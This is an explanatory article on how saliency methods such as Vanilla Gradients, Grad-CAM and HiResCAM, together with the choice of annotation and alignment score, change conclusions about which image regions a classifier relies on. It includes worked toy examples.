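# How the choice of saliency method changes conclusions about what an image classifier relies on

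## What do a saliency map and an alignment score measure?

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Most classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell from those settings why the network classified a given photograph as a dog. A saliency map is an attempt to explain such a result. It assigns each location in the image a number for its importance to the classifier's output, and is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. Researchers then compare the map with an annotation, a region that people have marked as relevant. An alignment score measures how well the two agree, and many researchers read a high score as a sign that the model decides for the right reasons.

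Dozens of saliency methods exist, and they define importance differently. Two common ones are Vanilla Gradients, which measures how much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly, and Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which works from the network's later layers. They often highlight different parts of the same image, so a model can look well aligned under one and badly aligned under the other.

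Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, an image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the dog logit contains one derivative for each pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit would change if that value, such as the green value of a pixel in the grass, increased by a tiny amount.

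A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs, perhaps at the dog's ears. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so the patterns become more complex and the grids coarser. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a network whose second layer responded to corners and edges, while its fourth had a filter for dog faces. The network took in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its fifth layer ended with 256 feature maps of 6 by 6.

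### Three meanings of "relies on"

Someone who says that the model relies on the dog's face could mean that the logit would change if the face pixels changed slightly (sensitivity), that the face supplied evidence which the network added into the logit (contribution), or that the logit would change if the face were removed (removal effect). One of these claims can be true when the others are false.

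A gradient measures sensitivity. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains that, for a car detector, sensitivity addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not what makes it a car in the first place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The flower pixels can get high sensitivity because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise its score, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Grass in front of the dog's paws could be highlighted for the same reason.

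Contribution is a matter of bookkeeping. In the strict version that Samek and colleagues (2016) describe in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, the values of all pixels must add up to the model's output. If the dog logit is 12, the face might account for 8, the body for 5 and the lawn for −1. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show with a model of two investments how far this can depart from sensitivity. The final capital is

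C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

An extra dollar in the second investment adds far more to C than one in the first, so C is more sensitive to x₂. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, so x₁ contributes more. Both rankings are correct because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that they also have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output.

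Zeiler and Fergus measured removal effects by sliding a grey square across their images and recording the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a second image, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on a car, but covering the wheel hurt the classification most. This mismatch makes it harder to infer what a classifier relies on from its feature maps.

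Removing part of an image is also ambiguous, because something must replace it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify 26 removal-based methods. Some replace the missing part with a neutral value, some average over a range of values, and some train separate models without the feature. The size of the removed part also affects the map. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey patches, only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject.

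In a linear model such as the investment one, a feature's contribution equals its removal effect if both use the same baseline (here, zero dollars). The two can differ in a neural network, which is not linear. For example, a classifier's dog logit might be 10 if it detects a face, a tail or both, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph that shows both clearly, slight changes to either don't affect the logit, so the sensitivity is zero everywhere. Covering only the face or only the tail doesn't affect it either, but covering both lowers it to 0. Contributions that add up to 10 must credit at least one of the two features, and the natural split is 5 each. Whether this model "relies on the face" therefore depends on whether "relies on" refers to sensitivity, removal effect or contribution.

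Vanilla Gradients measures sensitivity. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the feature maps' responses, which brings it closer to measuring contribution, though only on a coarse grid. Neither method tests what happens when part of the image is covered. But people who conclude from a map that a model "uses the dog and ignores the lawn" usually seem to mean a removal effect, because they expect the model to still recognize a dog on a beach. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against this inference. Gradient-based methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state, and in their view "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

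### What people mark

The annotation looks like the solid half of the comparison. It has gaps of its own.

A bounding box is a rectangle around the object. Boxes are easy to draw, and ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, includes them for some of its images. The box around our dog also contains the grass between its legs and above its back, so a model that relies on grass can be scored as if it relied on the dog.

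An outline of the dog excludes the surrounding grass, but it also treats everything outside the dog as irrelevant. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) note in *Shared Interest* that such an outline can be too large or too small. A person may need only the face to recognise a dog, but may need to see a player or a rink to recognise a small black disc as a hockey puck. A dermatologist who worked with them on a skin cancer classifier similarly pointed out that cancerous cells can lie beyond a lesion's pigmented border, so a saliency map that extends past the outline may be highlighting cancerous tissue.

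Human attention maps record where people looked, or which parts they chose to see, while doing the task. This comes closer to how people decide, but people can look at something that plays no part in their decision, and they take in a lot without looking straight at it, such as a whole lawn. The values are also graded, so a researcher has to pick a cut-off before counting overlap.

The choice of annotation can hide large differences between models. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) trained three classifiers to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, and all three reached 92 or 93% accuracy. They then checked which part of the face contained the highest point of each Grad-CAM map. For one model, it was in the mouth region in 84% of images. For another, it was there in only 0.2% and on the nose in 54%. Yet all three models scored above 99% when measured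 against the skin of the face, a region that includes most of the others.

### The scores

Let G be the set of pixels in the annotation and S the salient region, the pixels left after a threshold has cut off the low values of the map. Vertical bars count pixels, ∩ means "in both" and ∪ means "in at least one". Boggust and colleagues use three scores, all between 0 and 1:

- IoU (intersection over union) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
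- Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the annotation that the salient region covers
- Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the salient region that lies inside the annotation

In a 10-by-10-pixel version of the photograph, the box around the dog has 40 pixels, and the dog fills 25 of them. The salient region has 20 pixels: 12 on the dog, 3 on the grass inside the box and 5 on the grass outside it.

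| | Against the box | Against the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pixels | 15 | 12 |
| IoU | 15/45 = 0.33 | 12/33 = 0.36 |
| Ground truth coverage | 15/40 = 0.38 | 12/25 = 0.48 |
| Saliency coverage | 15/20 = 0.75 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

The model and the map are the same in both columns. Switching from box to outline raises two of the scores and lowers the third.

IoU adds no information beyond the two coverages. Since |G ∪ S| = |G| + |S| − |G ∩ S|, dividing through by the overlap gives

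1/IoU = 1/(ground truth coverage) + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1

whenever there is any overlap at all. A middling IoU can therefore come from a small salient region entirely on the dog or from a huge one that swallows the dog and half the lawn. Those are very different findings about a model, and only the coverages separate them.

Two other scores need no threshold. The Pointing Game, from Zhang, Bargal and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, looks only at the map's highest point. It counts a hit if that point lies inside the annotation and a miss if not:

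accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Zhang and colleagues computed this for each object category and then averaged across categories, whereas Bang and colleagues average over images. The original version also widened every annotation by 15 pixels so that very coarse maps would not be penalized for near misses.

A baseline that always points at the centre of the image, without using a model, scored 69.5% in the Pointing Game on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Gradient maps from three networks scored between 76.0% and 79.3%. Photographers put things in the middle, so a score of 75% on such images is much less impressive than it sounds. On COCO, a collection of more crowded scenes, the centre baseline scored only 27.7%.

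The remaining score is the share of the map's total mass that falls inside the annotation:

mass share = (sum of map values inside G) / (sum of all map values)

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the "energy-based pointing game", which measures the share of a saliency map's mass that falls inside the object's bounding box. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before applying this measure, and Grad-CAM scored 47.76% on 1,000 random ImageNet images. A uniform map would score the fraction of the image that the box covers, so 48% is a good score when the object is small but a poor one when it fills the frame.

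### From one image to a whole model

Boggust and colleagues designed the coverage scores for sorting images, because looking through saliency maps one by one is slow and tempts people to cherry-pick. An analyst can find, for example, every correctly classified image with high saliency coverage and low ground truth coverage, where part of the object was apparently enough. A correct classification with low IoU suggests that context in the background helped, such as the helmet in a picture of a snowmobile. The researchers named eight such patterns. After a half-hour session with the skin cancer classifier, the dermatologist said "I would discard the model" because so many of the maps highlighted surrounding skin or stray artefacts.

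The absolute level of the scores hardly matters for that kind of work, since the analyst goes on to look at the images. But Boggust and colleagues said that scores can be compared only when they come from the same saliency method and the same rule for setting the threshold. They explained that Vanilla Gradients tends to leave sparse, noisy sets of pixels, while Grad-CAM leaves connected regions, which often score higher.

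Bang and colleagues took the scores a step further. Their "explanation alignment" is the average of a score A over all N images in a dataset,

EA = (1/N) · (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N)

and they propose to report it next to accuracy, as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons. This turns a tool for finding interesting images into a property of the model. Or so it appears. Every term in the sum also depends on the saliency method, the annotation and, for IoU, the threshold, and averaging over more images does not make that dependence go away.

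The idea does work when the contrast is stark. Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one model on images where the colour matched the digit and another on images where the colour was random. Both models were at least 98% accurate on test images where the colour matched the digit. Under Vanilla Gradients, the map's highest point fell on the digit in 69.9% of images for the random-colour model and in 4.8% for the matched-colour model, whose maps peaked on the square in 93.7% of images. This result is convincing because a separate check that involves no saliency map supports it. When the researchers randomised the colours, the matched-colour model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 46.1%.

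Their test on smiles is harder to interpret. A classifier trained on data in which hair colour correlated with smiling never had its Grad-CAM peak on the mouth, while one trained on balanced data had it there in only 26.3% of images. The difference between the two classifiers is informative, but the 26.3% alone is not, because cheeks and eyes also show a smile and the annotation left them out. Comparing it with the 69.9% for digits doesn't show that the smile classifier is less aligned either, because the task, the annotation and the saliency method all differ. Bang and colleagues scored 195 ImageNet classifiers and found that the range of scores changed with the saliency method. Like *Shared Interest*, they advise using a single method when comparing models.

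## Why do Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM mark different places in the same image?

Both methods start from derivatives of the same logit, but Grad-CAM also takes into account how strongly the feature maps responded at each location. If a pixel has a large derivative in a place where the feature maps barely responded, Vanilla Gradients will highlight that place and Grad-CAM usually won't.

### From pixels to a gradient map

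Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier simple enough to read directly. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S(I) = w·I + b

Here I is the image written as one long list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a large influence on the score. A deep network has no such list, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to a particular image I₀, however, it behaves almost like a linear model, and the weights of that stand-in are the derivatives of the logit:

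S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three per pixel. To get one number per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three:

M(i,j) = max over colours c of |w(i,j,c)|

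If the derivatives for a pixel on the dog's ear are 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map shows 0.7. The map drops the minus sign, so it doesn't show that more green would lower the dog logit.

By this definition, the bright pixels are those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it. They also didn't treat the map as an outline of the object, because it might cover only the most distinctive part. To locate an object, they used the brightest 5% of pixels to learn its colours and the dimmest 30% to learn the background's, then used a colour-based segmentation program to separate the two.

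### From feature maps to a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer, normally the last one. The *Grad-CAM* paper gives two reasons for this choice: late convolutional layers respond to meaningful things such as object parts, and their feature maps keep the locations of those things, which are lost in the fully connected layers that follow.

Let A_k(i,j) be the value of feature map k in cell (i,j), and let Z be the number of cells in each map. Grad-CAM first computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell and averages these derivatives within each feature map:

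α_k = (1/Z) · Σ over i,j of ∂S/∂A_k(i,j)

The result is one weight per feature map. If the logit would rise when a "dog ear" map gets stronger, that map receives a positive weight. The method then adds up the feature maps with these weights, cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σ over k of α_k · A_k(i,j))

Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image, and rescaling makes the values run from 0 to 1. The grid is 14 by 14 in the VGG networks that the paper used and 7 by 7 in many others. Each cell in a 7-by-7 grid corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, so a smooth heatmap of 50,176 pixels is computed from only 49 numbers.

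Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with zero because, according to the paper, negative cells probably belong to other classes. This step has a large effect. In a test on ImageNet, the researchers drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with the box that people had drawn. Their box was wrong for 59.65% of images with this step and for 74.98% without it. At least one step of Grad-CAM therefore has the side benefit of making maps match human annotations better, so a close match may partly reflect the method rather than the model.

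### When Grad-CAM measures evidence exactly

Many classifiers end in a very simple way. They average each of the last feature maps down to one number (global average pooling) and feed these numbers into one linear layer. With w_k as the weight that connects feature map k to the class "dog", the logit is

S = b + Σ over k of w_k · (1/Z) · Σ over i,j of A_k(i,j)

The derivative of S with respect to any cell of feature map k is w_k/Z, the same for all cells. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so α_k = w_k/Z, and the Grad-CAM total for a cell, before the removal of negative values, is

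(1/Z) · Σ over k of w_k · A_k(i,j)

This is activation times class weight. Apart from the constant 1/Z, which the rescaling removes, it is also the formula of an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), from which Grad-CAM takes its name. The cells' totals add up to S − b, so each cell's total is exactly what that cell contributes to the logit, and "evidence" is a fair word for it.

Even here, once the negative cells are removed and the rest are rescaled, the values no longer add up to the original sum, so the finished map shows only the relative size of the positive evidence. Each cell in the last layer also contains information from a much wider area than the patch of image underneath it. A bright cell over the dog's head therefore shows where the network recorded the evidence, but some of that evidence may have come from pixels further away.

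### Eight pixels and two correct maps

A toy network makes the difference easy to check by hand. Its image has eight pixels, which form four cells of two. Each cell computes

A = max(0, 3 × first pixel − second pixel)

and the logit is the sum of the four cells. Vanilla Gradients needs the derivative for each pixel. Grad-CAM needs the derivative for each cell, which is 1 everywhere, so its map is just the activations divided by the largest one. (To keep things simple, both pixels receive their cell's value without any blending.)

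| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cell | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Activation of the cell | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Derivative of the logit | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Vanilla Gradients | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

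The logit is 5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 5.6. Vanilla Gradients gives cells 1, 2 and 4 equal importance, while Grad-CAM assigns nearly all of it to cell 1.

Raising pixel 3 from 0.5 to 0.6 raises its cell from 0.5 to 0.8 and the logit from 5.6 to 5.9. Raising pixel 1 by 0.1 also raises the logit to 5.9. For predicting the effect of small changes like these, Vanilla Gradients is right to give the two pixels the same value. Someone who relied on Grad-CAM would wrongly expect the change to pixel 1 to have ten times the effect.

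We can measure how much a cell contributes to the current score by setting both of its pixels to zero. This lowers the logit from 5.6 to 0.6 for cell 1, a drop of 5. The drop is 0.5 for cell 2 and 0.1 for cell 4. These drops are in exactly the same proportions as the values in the Grad-CAM map, but they can't be inferred from the Vanilla Gradients map.

The choice of saliency method also changes an alignment score, even when the network is the same and both scores are correct. If people had marked cell 1 as the object, the share of the map's mass inside the annotation would be 4/12, or 33%, for Vanilla Gradients and 2/2.24, or 89%, for Grad-CAM.

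Pixel 2 counts against the class, since setting it to zero would raise the logit to 6.6, but neither map shows this. Vanilla Gradients drops the minus sign, and Grad-CAM gives pixel 2 the same positive score as its neighbour because it can't distinguish pixels within a cell. Cell 3 is blank in both maps only because it is switched off. Raising pixel 5 from 0 to 1 would switch it on and add 2 to the logit.

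Grad-CAM matches removal so closely here because each pixel feeds only one cell and the logit is the sum of the cells. In a real network, pixels feed many overlapping cells and later layers may combine them in more complicated ways, so the evidence in a region can differ from the effect of removing it, as it did for the dog with a face and a tail. Part of the difference between the Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM maps comes from the layer at which each method works rather than from the formula.

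### Two classes in one picture

The missing sign matters more when an image contains two kinds of object. If the toy network has a second class, "cat", whose logit is minus the sum of the cells, its derivatives have the same sizes as those for "dog" but opposite signs. The two classes therefore get identical Vanilla Gradients maps. The Grad-CAM totals for "cat" are all zero or negative, so its Grad-CAM map is blank.

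This also happens in real networks, but to a lesser degree. In the *Grad-CAM* paper's photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for the cat class and only the dog for the dog class. Methods that trace gradients back to the pixels produced nearly the same heatmap for both classes.

People also notice the difference, though less than one might hope. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed participants an animal photograph with four maps, one for each of the network's top four classes, and asked which map belonged to the true class. Participants chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, the most accurate of the nine methods tested, and 31.7% with Vanilla Gradients, compared with 25% for guessing. Each survey had only 20 to 25 respondents.

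### Why gradient maps look noisy

Researchers disagree about whether the scattered specks in a typical Vanilla Gradients map are really noise.

Some of the speckle comes from differentiation itself, which favours rapid changes over slow ones. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) calls this the spectral bias of the gradient operation. A wave a·sin(ωx) has the slope aω·cos(ωx), so its height gets multiplied by its frequency ω. Suppose the logit varies along some direction as

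10·sin(x) + 0.1·sin(200x)

The slow wave is a hundred times as tall as the ripple, but its slope never exceeds 10, while the ripple's slope reaches 20. A gradient would therefore mostly reflect the ripple, even though the ripple can never change the logit by more than 0.2.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) looks for a cause in the network's architecture. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps in stages, often by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. When the gradient is computed backwards through the network, the pixel with the largest value receives the whole derivative and the others in its window receive zero. For a 2-by-2 window and a derivative of 4, max-pooling passes back 4, 0, 0 and 0, whereas average-pooling would pass back 1, 1, 1 and 1. Repeated over the whole grid, this produces a checkerboard pattern. Strided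 layers, which shrink the grid by moving their filters more than one step at a time, have a similar effect.

Muzellec and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split gradients into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine patterns (high frequencies). In a ResNet50, the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. The same happened in an untrained copy, so training was not the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made the high frequencies much weaker. In VGG16, max-pooling with a stride of one also produced fewer high frequencies than max-pooling with a stride of two or four.

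They then tested whether the fine patterns carry useful information. They used the gradient, with and without its high frequencies, to predict the network's output for slightly altered images. The filtered gradient predicted the output almost as well as the full one, and far better than a gradient of zeros or one with its values shuffled.

In their second test, they scored the maps' faithfulness by adding pixels to a blank image in the map's order of importance, deleting pixels from the original in the same order, and subtracting the second probability curve from the first. They chose the filter's cut-off on one set of 1,280 ImageNet images and scored the maps on another 1,280. On the ResNet50, filtering raised Vanilla Gradients' score from 0.18 to 0.28. Grad-CAM scored 0.31, so removing fine detail closed about three quarters of the gap between the two methods.

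This is good evidence that much of the gap between the methods comes from fine texture, but it has limits. The researchers chose the cut-off to maximize the same score that later improved, although they did so on different images. A second measure correlates the importance of random sets of pixels with the drop in the classifier's score when those pixels are removed. It went from 0.40 to 0.39 after filtering, and Grad-CAM also scored 0.40. Muzellec and colleagues suspect that this measure favours fine-grained maps, because random fine maps scored 0.31 on it and random coarse ones scored 0.14. In a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches instead of pooling, filtering raised the faithfulness of Vanilla Gradients only from 0.09 to 0.10.

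A year later, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, questioned whether the specks should be called "noise". They argue that the specks appear because the network responds to fine detail, sometimes to individual pixels. They attribute this to the ReLU, the function max(0, x) that most convolutional networks apply after each layer. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the slope of a network containing thousands of ReLUs can also change abruptly. They also argue mathematically that when neighbouring pixels are similar, as in photographs, abrupt changes in the network's function appear as fine texture in the gradient map.

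Their main experiment supports this. They trained networks that differed only in the sharpness of that corner, and the gradient maps became smoother as the corner became rounder. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the average frequency of the maps fell by about half, from 0.390 to 0.202 in their units. They did not filter the maps, so the drop came from the networks themselves being smoother.

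The two accounts are compatible. Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly at a max-pooling layer, because slightly changing a value that isn't the largest in its window leaves the layer's output unchanged as long as another value remains larger. The checkerboard therefore accurately shows sensitivity to tiny changes. It is an artifact only if the goal is to find out what the network has learned about dogs, because an untrained network produces the checkerboard too. Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that a smoothed map no longer describes the original network's sensitivity, but most users aren't interested in sensitivity to such small changes, as Muzellec and colleagues correctly argue.

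Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured how far each method's maps depart from the plain gradient in average frequency, which they call the explanation gap. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the gap was 0.130 for Grad-CAM and 0.031 for the next-highest method. Vanilla Gradients has a gap of zero by definition, because the measure uses the gradient as its reference. The large gap confirms that Grad-CAM is a poor guide to sensitivity, but it doesn't establish whether Grad-CAM is also a poor guide to evidence.

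### Where Grad-CAM's averaging goes wrong

Draelos and Carin (2020) made that second criticism in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, where they object to averaging the derivatives within each feature map. If the network uses global average pooling, those derivatives are all equal, so averaging them loses nothing. Without it, the network can use the same feature differently in different places, and averaging removes those differences.

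Two locations are enough to show the problem. Take one feature map with activations of 1 on the left and 5 on the right, followed by a linear layer with a weight of 4 on the left and 0 on the right. The logit is

4 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 4

and all of it comes from the left. The derivatives are 4 and 0, and their average is 2. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 2, gets 2 and 10, and rescales them to 0.2 and 1. The brightest spot in the map is a location that the network ignores completely.

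Grad-CAM can even peak on evidence against the class. If the activations are 1 on the left and 1.5 on the right, and their weights are 4 and −2, the right-hand location lowers the logit by 3. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average weight, which is 1, so it shows 1 on the left and 1.5 on the right.

Draelos and Carin propose a small repair called HiResCAM. It skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the feature maps:

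H(i,j) = Σ over k of ∂S/∂A_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j)

This gives 4 and 0 in the first example, and 4 and −3 in the second. If a network has a single fully connected layer after the last feature maps, the derivatives are that layer's weights, so the values of H add up to the logit minus its constant. HiResCAM then shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the logit. Neither method is guaranteed to do this when there are several fully connected layers.

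For many popular classifiers, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin prove this for any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, and they list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. To see a difference, they had to build variants of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They fine-tuned these on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects from 20 classes, and measured the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the true cell-level evidence. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was zero, but this follows mathematically and is not an experimental finding.

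Although Grad-CAM misrepresented the evidence the network used, its maps overlapped slightly more with the outlines people drew than HiResCAM's did. Its average IoU was 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% for the DenseNet variant, with the best threshold chosen for each method and class. Draelos and Carin suspected that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the highlight beyond the places the network used, and that the spread happens to cover more of the object. They collected 3,750 judgements from crowd workers on 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of judgements called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% chose HiResCAM. For potted plants, 22% chose Grad-CAM and 68% chose HiResCAM.

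An unfaithful map can also make a network look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin show chest scans where Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs for the same network and scan.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) arranges the derivatives in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each value in a column with the column's average, which amounts to assuming that the derivatives follow a flat pattern across the image. The paper proves that this never approximates the full table more closely than the best single pattern estimated from the derivatives, and that it is equally close only if the flat pattern is already the dominant one. The last block of a ResNet meets this condition exactly, which agrees with the earlier proof.

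They measured overlap by dividing the share of a map's mass inside the annotation by the share of the image that the annotation covers, so a uniform map scores 1. On brain scans with tumours, Grad-CAM scored 1.65 and HiResCAM 2.02. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the scores were 1.53 and 1.63. HiResCAM is ahead here, although it was behind on IoU in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different networks and different scores, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do rule out any general claim that averaging improves alignment. The highest scores, 2.19 and 1.72, went to a third method that keeps only the few strongest patterns in the derivatives and discards much of the rest, so the map closest to the full gradient was again not the one closest to the annotation.

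In other cases, the repair changes almost nothing. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which turns computer viruses and similar programs into images and classifies them, compares both kinds of map for two representative samples. The differences were so small that the researchers used only Grad-CAM for their measurements. Two samples are not many, but they suggest that even when two maps can be proven to differ in principle, the difference in a given network may be small.

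In the most direct test of the flaw, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*) trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet with all the weights applied to the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps fixed at zero. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image's area, therefore could not affect any logit. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for a version without this constraint. The researchers then made two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the bottom 54 rows and another of the same class above them.

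Grad-CAM highlighted the invisible animals too. On average, 22.7% of the map's magnitude (the square root of its summed squares) lay in the blind strip for one set and 21.6% for the other. A uniform map would have had 49% there, so Grad-CAM highlighted the visible animal more strongly, but the correct figure is zero, which HiResCAM achieved on both sets.

HiResCAM made a different error, however. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the logit. The pixels in between do affect it, because the filters overlap and carry information from those pixels up into cells that the network uses. A cell-level method can't credit them. Vanilla Gradients would handle this case better than either CAM method, because its map must be zero where pixels can't affect the logit, and it can still show the pixels just above that strip.

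## Does the difference come from the method or from the layer and resolution?

Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM differ both in their formulas and in the layer where researchers apply them. Vanilla Gradients takes derivatives back to the input pixels. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, and in a ResNet only average pooling and one linear layer follow it. When the two maps disagree, either the formula or the layer could be responsible.

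In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated the effect of the method from that of the layer and resolution by applying each method at several layers. They split the network in two, treated the first part as fixed preprocessing of the image, and used the method to explain only the second part. Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last convolutional layer, while Vanilla Gradients explains the whole network. Grad-CAM therefore has an easier task, because the network it explains is much shallower.

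### Four photographs in a grid

To score the maps, Rao and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid of 448 by 448 pixels. They then computed a map for one of the four classes and measured how much of it fell in the right quarter:

L = (sum of positive map values in the right quarter) / (sum of positive map values in the whole grid)

This is the mass share again, with a whole photograph as the annotation. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. Because the annotation includes the photograph's background, highlighting the lawn around a dog does not lower a map's score.

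The researchers used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so each quarter should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. This assumption can fail when two classes look alike. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the second dog affected the logit for the first dog's breed, so a map that correctly showed this would score lower.

The experiment used 500 grids, which gave 2,000 maps per method, and two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. Every method was applied at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

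### Changing the layer and keeping the formula

At the pixels, all the gradient-based methods did badly. Their maps were noisy and hardly reflected the grid. Two of these methods improved greatly at later layers:

- Input-times-gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative.
- Integrated Gradients gradually changes a baseline, such as a black image, into the photograph. It averages each pixel's derivative along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel.

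At a later layer, both methods use feature-map values instead of pixel values. At the last convolutional layer, they localized about as well as Grad-CAM, and Rao and colleagues concluded that the methods "may have similar explanatory power when compared on an equal footing".

For ResNet18, however, this agreement is mathematically guaranteed, apart from small effects of enlarging the maps. The network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so every cell of a feature map has the same derivative. Grad-CAM's averaging therefore changes nothing, and input-times-gradient at this layer gives each cell the same total as Grad-CAM. The derivative also stays the same from the baseline to the photograph, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives that total too. VGG11 is more informative because it has max-pooling and several fully connected layers after its last convolutional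 layer, so the methods could have disagreed, but they still scored about the same.

Plain gradients behaved differently. On ResNet18, their map at the last convolutional layer is uniform because every location has the same derivatives, so it scores 0.25 regardless of what the photographs show. On VGG11, the maps at that layer were very noisy and only slightly stronger in the correct quarter. They also had a checkerboard pattern, which Rao and colleagues traced to the max-pooling after that layer.

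Applying Grad-CAM to the input pixels doesn't work either. The only "feature maps" there are the three colour channels, and Grad-CAM gives each a single weight, so the result is little more than a recoloured copy of the picture. On VGG11, these maps traced edges in all four photographs, whatever the class, and their median score was below that of a uniform map.

| | At the pixels | At the last convolutional layer |
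|---|---|---|
| Derivative only | Noisy, poor localization | Uniform on ResNet18, very noisy on VGG11 |
| Derivative times value | Noisy, poor localization | About as good as Grad-CAM |

Good localization on the grids required both a late layer, where the features are specific to objects, and a formula that accounts for how strongly those features responded.

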